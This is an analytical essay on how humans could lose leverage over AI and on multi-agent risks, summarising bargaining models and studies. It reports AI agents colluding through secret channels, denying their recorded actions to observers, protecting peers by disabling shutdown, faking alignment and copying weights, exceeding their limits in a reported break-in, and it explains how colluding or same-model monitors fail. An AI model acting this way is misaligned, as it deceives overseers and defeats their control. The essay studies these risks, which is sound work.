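Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Consider granting AIs freedom*, is more optimistic about AI that doesn't need people. In the comments on the post, he argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less important. He compares them to hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of anyone else's goals today. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, other people would have more reason to oppose them.

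This is a good argument about two of the four routes to harm. An AI system has no reason to remove people as an obstacle if they can't obstruct it, and no reason to coerce them if it doesn't need their compliance. But it could still gain by taking their resources, and it could harm them through neglect. Farmers wanted the land that hunter-gatherers used, and took over much of it whether or not its inhabitants had any influence.

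An AI system can gain an incentive to attack people even as they have less worth taking, if their ability to defend it shrinks faster. Suppose people hold resources worth 20 to the system and could make it lose 30 in a fight. It does better to leave them alone. If their resources later fall to 2 and they could make it lose 3, it still does better to leave them alone. But if they could make it lose only 1, it gains 1 by attacking.

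Barnett considers the objection that AI might treat people as people treat wild animals, which often die when somebody clears a forest. He gives three reasons to doubt it:

- People can negotiate, trade and make agreements, so AI systems could include them in their institutions.
- AI systems might develop norms against harming weaker agents, because newer systems may one day surpass them too.
- People might enhance their own abilities, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers.

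These possibilities are not strong reasons to expect safety. The ability to negotiate is of little use to people who have nothing to offer or withhold. AI systems could agree to protect older AI systems but not people, although a norm that protected every weaker agent might be simpler and harder to abuse. And people might be losing the resources they would need to pay for enhancements.

In a reply to Barnett, Steven Byrnes worried that a peaceful settlement could amount to extortion. AI systems that didn't care about people could gain by agreeing among themselves to take everything people owned. People would then pay them not to, and would have less to offer over time. Barnett answered that the economy is positive-sum, so even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended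 this. An AI system indifferent to people would have no reason to pay for their retirement just because growth made it affordable.

Barnett's conclusion holds if AI systems can get what they want without taking anything people need, or if they would lose more than they gained by taking it. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing in the first case, because δ is then zero. The relationship would no longer be a mutualism, but nobody would be worse off than before AI.

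People may also want to be able to correct an AI, and it may refuse this even if it is willing to leave them their resources. Suppose people care as much about control as about consumption, and full control would give them a 50% chance of correcting the AI in a way that left it with nothing it wanted. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it will accept their control only if its alignment is at least 0.50. If better oversight raises the chance of correction to 100%, the minimum rises to 0.67. More effective oversight requires more alignment from an AI that is free to refuse it. Unlike the earlier minimum, this one doesn't approach 1 as the AI becomes more capable.

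### Mitochondria and working horses

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes moved into the host cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over the mitochondria.

But a host may lose a partner it no longer needs. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them, even though horses had been useful for thousands of years.

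Mohseni uses these cases to argue that unequal partnerships last when the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls the weaker one's reproduction. Neither condition would be very reassuring for people. If AI controlled human reproduction, people might survive, but only as a domesticated species.

The parallels with horses and mitochondria also have limits. Horses didn't own farms and had no say in agricultural policy or whether tractors were built, whereas people own nearly everything that AI currently runs on and can see the danger coming. Nobody planned how mitochondria evolved, but developers can try to build AI that cares about people. We can learn from horses that being useful doesn't protect a group once its usefulness ends, but not what happens if the group uses its power before then.

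### When the owners of AI stop needing everyone else

If AI remains an obedient tool, Mohseni's model applies instead to the people who control it. They depend less on everyone else as AI takes over more work, and α becomes the weight they give to other people's welfare.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society gradually, without any sudden attack by AI. People influence governments and markets explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly because governments and companies need their labour. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies serve people largely because people have money to spend, which most of them have because companies need their work.

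Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even some autocrats a reason to educate their citizens and avoid mistreating them too badly. If a government spends 10 on a child's education and later collects an extra 15 in taxes as a result, it has a financial reason to pay for the education. If AI does most of the work and the education adds only 2 to tax revenue, that reason disappears. The government may still pay because voters insist or its leaders care about children.

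Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments to rely less on people, even if their leaders dislike it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to a faster rival. If people expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, so the shortage of skilled people arrives early and makes AI more necessary. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money to influence politics and public opinion.

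People could be disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, they may be rich by today's standards but have little influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems or their owners outbid them for land and energy. They might have plenty of cheap entertainment and still be unable to afford a home.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Drago and Laine, compares the owners of AI to the rulers of states with large oil revenues. Such rulers can finance themselves without taxing many workers, so they have less reason to invest in their citizens or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect powerful people to lose their incentive to invest in everyone else once AI supplies the labour. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later included in the series, argues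 that AI would also entrench those who already have power. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money.

The comparison with oil supports the claim about incentives, but it also shows that institutions matter. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, sharing much of the wealth through public services. This suggests that countries should secure people's political power before AI replaces most of their labour. But oil-rich rulers still need people to run the government, the police and the army, and rulers who could replace these people with AI would be harder to restrain.

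*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out important mechanisms. The most doubtful step in these accounts is the inference that people who lose their economic usefulness will also lose political power. Pensioners do little paid work in most democracies, yet governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. This shows that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners have allies that an entire population without work might lack, because they have working relatives and most workers expect to retire.

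Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the owners of AI might use their wealth to weaken the vote itself. How likely this is depends on the country. Their account shows how several incentives could reinforce each other, but it doesn't establish how quickly this would happen or whether voters would stop it. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this outcome, though they don't claim it is inevitable.

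### Leverage belongs to whoever controls the bottleneck

AI may continue to depend on people for a long time without most people benefiting. By Emerson's rule, a person has little power over an AI system if somebody else can do the same job.

Suppose an AI system would lose 40 without people to maintain its data centres, and either of two towns could do the work. Each town had a payoff of 10 before AI, but without the contract it would now have only 6 because energy has become more expensive. If one town asks for enough to bring its payoff to 20, the other can offer to accept 19. They keep undercutting each other until the winner's payoff is also 6. Both towns are then worse off than before AI, even though the system needs one of them to run. If they negotiated together, they could demand a much larger share of the 40.

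Mohseni proves this for any number of identical groups that compete to supply the same input. A union can help by preventing its members from undercutting each other, but it loses its leverage when AI can do their work. Leverage from controlling something scarce, such as advanced chips, may last longer.

In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the computing that AI depends on. They stay above their pre-AI baseline without any alignment until θ exceeds 0.92. To do the same, the other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. But Mohseni also assumed that the majority had less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. When he gave them the same bargaining power and losses as the minority, they needed no alignment at a θ of 0.5. The gap therefore depends on how well the majority can organise and protect itself.

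Many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling chips and data centres, which could let people halt a dangerous system or demand a share of what it produces. But if a few companies or governments hold that control, everyone else depends on how they use it. A law that gave the public a share of the income from computing power, or a vote on how computing power is used, would spread the benefits more widely. People would have a better chance of passing such a law while the owners still needed their work.

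## Does having many AI agents make people safer?

People who deal with several AI systems instead of one might play them off against each other, as customers do with shops, or set some to watch the rest. But the systems could also fight and do damage around them, or work together against the people they are supposed to serve. The outcome depends on who competes with whom and who needs whom. Rivalry between AI agents helps people when the agents want something that people can give or refuse, but helps much less when the agents need each other more than they need people.

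*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two hospital agents each assume the other has ordered blood. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in an arms race. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when rival sellers' agents keep prices high.

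Training agents to cooperate better should reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it may make collusion easier. Aligning each agent with its own user won't prevent all conflict, because two faithful agents will still clash if their users want incompatible things. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to deal with one another.

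### AIs that compete to work with people

In the bargaining model from the previous section, an AI with an independence of 0.6 and all the bargaining power left people with just under 10% of the world's resources, although it would have given up to 40% for their help.

A second AI would change that. Suppose each AI would produce 6 alone and 10 with people's help if it kept all the resources, and that each tenth of the resources it gives to people reduces its output by 1. If one offers people 10%, the other can offer 15%, and the first can answer with 20%. The bidding stops at 40%, where the winner produces 6, the same as the loser working alone. People needed only 25% to be as well off as before AI, so competition has made them much better off.

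Mohseni shows that this kind of rivalry can raise people's share only up to 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence. If θ rises to 0.8, people can get at most 20%, which is too little to restore what they had before AI. If θ reaches 1, AIs don't need people's help, so no AI will bid for it, however many AIs there are.

The result assumes that people can work with only one of the AIs and that they negotiate as a single party. It also assumes that the AIs compete, but copies of one model, or several models run by one developer, may bargain as one. Even separate AIs have a reason to agree on a low offer. If the two AIs in the example offered people only 10% and took turns working with people, each would produce 9 half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 7.5 instead of 6.

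An agreement to underpay people gives each AI more reason to sabotage the other. At the full price of 40%, winning is worth no more than losing, so an AI has no reason to sabotage its rival. At 10%, winning is worth 3 more than losing, and because there are only two contestants, the saboteur gets the whole benefit.

### Which AIs spread?

Competition also affects which AIs exist later, since companies copy agents that do well and retire the others. Mohseni considers a population in which aligned variants leave some resources to people and misaligned variants leave none. If variants spread in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones have an advantage when the expected sanction against them is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to people. He counts any loss imposed on a variant as a sanction, whether it comes from a monitor, a developer who retires the variant or customers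 who leave it.

Suppose each aligned variant leaves 25% of its resources for people and keeps 75%. Monitors catch 60% of misaligned variants and take half of each one's resources, so the expected sanction is 30%. A misaligned variant then keeps 70% on average, less than an aligned one, and the misaligned variants die out.

Now suppose the monitors come from the same population and misaligned monitors never report anyone. The table shows what happens as misaligned variants become more common.

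| Misaligned share of the population | Misaligned variants caught | Expected sanction | A misaligned variant keeps | An aligned variant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 60% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| One tenth | 54% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| One sixth | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three tenths | 42% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The misaligned variants still die out when their share of the population is below one sixth, but above that they take over, because their spread weakens the monitoring. If the monitors took everything from the variants they caught, the tipping point would rise to about 58%. Monitors from outside the population would remove the tipping point, since they would catch just as many misaligned variants however common those became.

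Aligned variants need a larger expected sanction to protect them when they leave more for people. If they left people 0.35 instead of 0.25, an expected sanction of 0.30 would be too small from the start.

Whether this model fits depends on who does the selecting. Developers currently decide which AI models to copy, so the process may be closer to breeding animals than to natural selection, and developers could choose the variants that treat people best. But they can select only for what they can observe, and Mohseni expects monitoring to get harder as AI becomes more capable.

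One generous AI can't make up for the rest. If two AIs both care about people, each would prefer that the other provide for them. The one that cares more ends up giving resources to people, while the other keeps all of its own and grows. Mohseni proves that if any AI with resources is less aligned than a single independent AI would have to be, people's share eventually falls to or below what they need to be as well off as they were before AI. So a few well-meaning developers couldn't secure people's position by themselves.

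### AIs whose conflict harms bystanders

People can also lose from a contest they aren't part of. Suppose two companies' agents can attack each other's systems, which run on the same network as a town's hospital and shops. With each attack, the attacker gains 4 and the town loses 20. If neither company has a stake in the town, the town's loss doesn't affect either company's decision to attack.

Suppose one of the companies sells to the town and loses 0.3 for every 1 that the town loses. An attack in which the town loses 20 then yields the company 4 − 6 = −2, so it does better to hold back. If the company loses only 0.1 for every 1, the attack yields 4 − 2 = 2, so it does better to attack. The town is safe only if both companies lose enough when it is harmed, and one may lose a great deal while the other loses nothing.

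This harm comes from neglect, so a fairly small penalty can prevent it. If each company had to pay a quarter of the damage its attacks did to the town, an attack would leave it with a net loss of 1. But a court can't apply the penalty without knowing whose attack did the damage. When a hundred agents each add a little to an overloaded network, removing any one of them might change nothing, and each owner can use that as a defense. Hammond and colleagues list unclear accountability among the problems that groups of agents create, and recommend working out who is liable for harms that no single AI system caused.

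Agents already advise commanders in battle and trade assets worth millions. Some of the models that Cobben and colleagues tested recommended speeding up an arms race. Rivalry between agents can also hurt outsiders without any fighting. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, agents that emptied a shared battery then drew power from hospitals.

The speed at which AI agents act adds to the danger. In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading made the fall worse. Hammond and colleagues warn that systems that adapt to one another can create feedback loops of this kind, even when each would behave acceptably on its own.

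Having more competing AI agents doesn't clearly make bystanders safer or less safe. Each agent gains less from sabotage when it has many rivals, but a larger group of agents also has many more ways to do damage by accident.

### AIs that cooperate at people's expense

Two AIs that complement each other have a reason to preserve each other, and the extra value they get from working together may be taken from others.

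Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would take up an opportunity of this kind. They had groups of four agents play one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, claim what they are and challenge each other's claims. In Cleanup, players gather apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. The researchers offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or secret hints for the pair, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

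Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools as private and exclusive, but not as unfair. With this description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

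Four newer models also accepted the tools much more often when the description was neutral. Each figure in the table comes from 50 offers.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, described neutrally | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, described neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
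| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An agent that accepts a neutrally described tool may not notice that the tool is unfair. This is less serious than cheating knowingly, but it matters in practice because someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to mention unfairness. The two models that had always refused didn't accept tools merely because the wording was neutral, since they accepted harmless tools described in the same way at most 37% of the time.

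Acceptance also depended on the agents' instructions and the wording of the offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling the agents to maximise their survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. When the offer raised ethical concerns about the tool, the larger models accepted it at most 16% of the time.

The tools changed the games a lot, though the researchers tested only small open models. In Liar's Bar, pairs with a private channel showed each other their cards and agreed not to challenge one another. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. In both games, scores were also more unequal with the tools than without them.

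A group's safety depends partly on which models are in it, because a single model that reliably refuses to join secret alliances can protect everyone else from models that try to form them. GPT-4.1 almost always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to share the secret hints with, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts led to an alliance.

The researchers also asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 cases, the model denied a recorded acceptance, and it kept the tool in 65 of those. Nearly all the denials came when the model had been told that the observer could see only its public report. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting the tool in every such case, but it also often denied accepting fair tools. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting a tool. In a bluffing game, a false statement may seem like part of the play, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary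 work. They are still a good reason to check the system's records instead of asking the agents.

### Colluding on a shared task

In those games, the agents were rivals from the start. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion among agents that were supposed to work together on tasks such as transferring hospital patients and dividing up software jobs. They measured whether giving two agents a private channel improved the pair's results relative to the other agents' results, compared with having everyone use one public channel.

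Pairs of agents with a private channel gained an advantage in 11 of the 19 models tested (57.89%) without being told to favour themselves, and in 15 (78.95%) when told to maximise their joint reward. If the private channel made no difference, each model would still have roughly an even chance of showing some advantage by luck, so 11 or more out of 19 would do so about a third of the time, and 15 or more only about 1% of the time. The counts alone are therefore good evidence that agents can collude when told to, but weak evidence that they do it unprompted.

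The private channel also let the pair exchange more messages, which could help them even without any bad intent. In one exchange without the instruction, an agent told its partner which job it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. In another, with the instruction, an agent proposed steering the others towards the tedious jobs so that the pair could avoid them. A language model that read the messages found a clear increase in collusion in only two of the 19 models without the instruction, compared with 15 with it.

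The agents' actions often didn't match their messages. Some pairs planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Other pairs gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. A company that reads only the messages would miss these pairs, and one that looks only at results would miss failed attempts that might succeed next time.

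In the hospital task, the agents' success depended largely on whether their coalition included the agent that handed out supplies. Coalitions with this agent could usually favour themselves while the hospitals' overall results stayed normal, so monitoring the total would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers told such a coalition to sabotage the task, the overall shortfall rose from 0.04–0.09 to 0.16–0.30, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to do damage. Emerson's rule predicts this difference, since the other agents depended on the supplier, and it suggests that a company should watch that agent most closely.

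Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against other evidence each significantly reduced collusion. Checking claims matters because false ones became more convincing when more agents repeated them. When several agents falsely said that a colleague was away all week, the other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars.

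### Rules with and without penalties

A written ban is cheaper than an audit, but it may not work. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban with an enforced set of rules in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. Firms in such markets can collude without communicating if each comes to dominate one product and leaves the other to its rival.

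The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs. The firms had no rules in the first arrangement, and their instructions prohibited collusion in the second. In the third, a program with fixed, public rules monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 100%, and firms could earn credits by returning to competition.

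The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The average was 3.1 without rules and 3.0 with the written ban, but 1.8 with enforcement. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs without rules to 5.6% with enforcement. All six combinations of models improved.

Contest theory suggests that a fixed fine deters less in a bigger market, but a fine set as a share of profit deters just as well.

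However, the program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the collusion score measured those same things. The experiment therefore shows that the agents responded to penalties for a particular pattern, but it is weaker evidence about whether customers got lower prices. Two firms that both produced too little of both products would raise prices without raising the score, so a regulator would need to watch prices as well.

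### AIs that check one another

If people can't keep up with AI agents, they may have to use other AI agents to supervise them. Adding more checkers helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss 20% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. But if the checkers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three may still miss the same 20%.

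The checkers also need a reason to report what they find. Suppose two agents review each other's work, and each has made a mistake. An agent gains 2 for reporting the other's mistake and loses 5 if its own is reported.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | −3, −3 | 2, −5 |
| A stays silent | −5, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma that benefits people, because they want both mistakes reported. If the same two agents review each other every day, they may learn to stay silent. Changing the pairs often and hiding who made each report would make that silence harder to maintain, just as Yao and colleagues' agents cooperated less when they couldn't tell who was cooperating.

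A checker might also spare another agent even when the checker gains nothing. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., ICML 2026) found that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another AI model. The models introduced errors into their responses, switched off shutdown mechanisms, pretended to be aligned and copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another location.

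The experiments gave the model a history with the other agent, including a trust score based on how well they had worked together. A good partner scored 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. Depending on the version, the model found this history in a company file, in both the file and its instructions, or in a memory summary it retrieved. In one task, the model had to grade the other agent's work, which was bad enough that an honest grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In another, the model was moving files from a server that was about to close. Its instructions were to leave old files behind, including the one that held the other agent's weights.

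Nobody asked the model to protect anyone. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the model learned about the relationship from documents and then acted on it (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). But a prominent record of friendly cooperation is still a strong hint to the model about what kind of story it is in. According to *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, critics suspected that the set-up shaped the result and that the models may have realised they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter replied that the researchers "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation".

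Other researchers repeated some of the experiments in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* and confirmed that the models tended to protect their peers, and protected good partners more than bad ones. They couldn't confirm how large the effect was. The rates of peer protection they measured for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team, which ran the original experiments, then retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and also got different results, so the rate for a particular model may not hold for long.

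The replication also tested whether the models protected other agents out of loyalty to AIs. When the researchers replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the agent. The models may therefore be lenient towards anyone they have worked with, which is less worrying than AIs siding with each other against people. It's still a problem for supervision, because a lenient checker lets bad work through.

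With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected peers more, while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protected them less. When Kimi K2.5 did protect a peer, it nearly always acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification, so clearer instructions might not help much in those cases.

Agents have also helped each other outside such staged experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. It reported in August that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that many of them had cooperated in the attack. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* adds that agents took unauthorised actions to help their peers.

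The case is stronger evidence that agents can organise themselves than the games are, because the target was a real company. It doesn't show that the agents valued one another, since agents working on similar problems can complement each other simply because one can use what another has found, which gives each a reason to share. Separate agents may not stay separate, so a company that relies on one agent to report another has to make sure that the two can't reach each other, and check this from its own records.

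The table sets out the motive in each of the four settings and what changes the risk to people.

| Setting | The agents' motive | What raises the risk | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs compete to work with people | To win people's help by offering them more | AIs need people less, bidders agree on low offers, or misaligned variants spread unpunished | People bargain together, bidders stay independent, and sanctions exceed the share that aligned variants leave to people |
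| AIs fight near bystanders | To beat a rival, with no gain from the harm to bystanders | Neither side needs the bystanders, agents react too fast for people to step in, or nobody can trace the damage | Owners pay for the damage, and both sides have a stake in the bystanders |
| AIs cooperate at people's expense | To share what they take from outsiders | Agents have private channels, or a coalition includes the agent that controls supplies | Auditors check messages and claims, fines grow with profits, and some agents refuse to collude |
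| AIs check one another | To earn a reward for reporting, or to spare a partner | The same agents always review each other, or the checkers share blind spots | Monitors come from outside the group, pairs change often, and people check the system's records |
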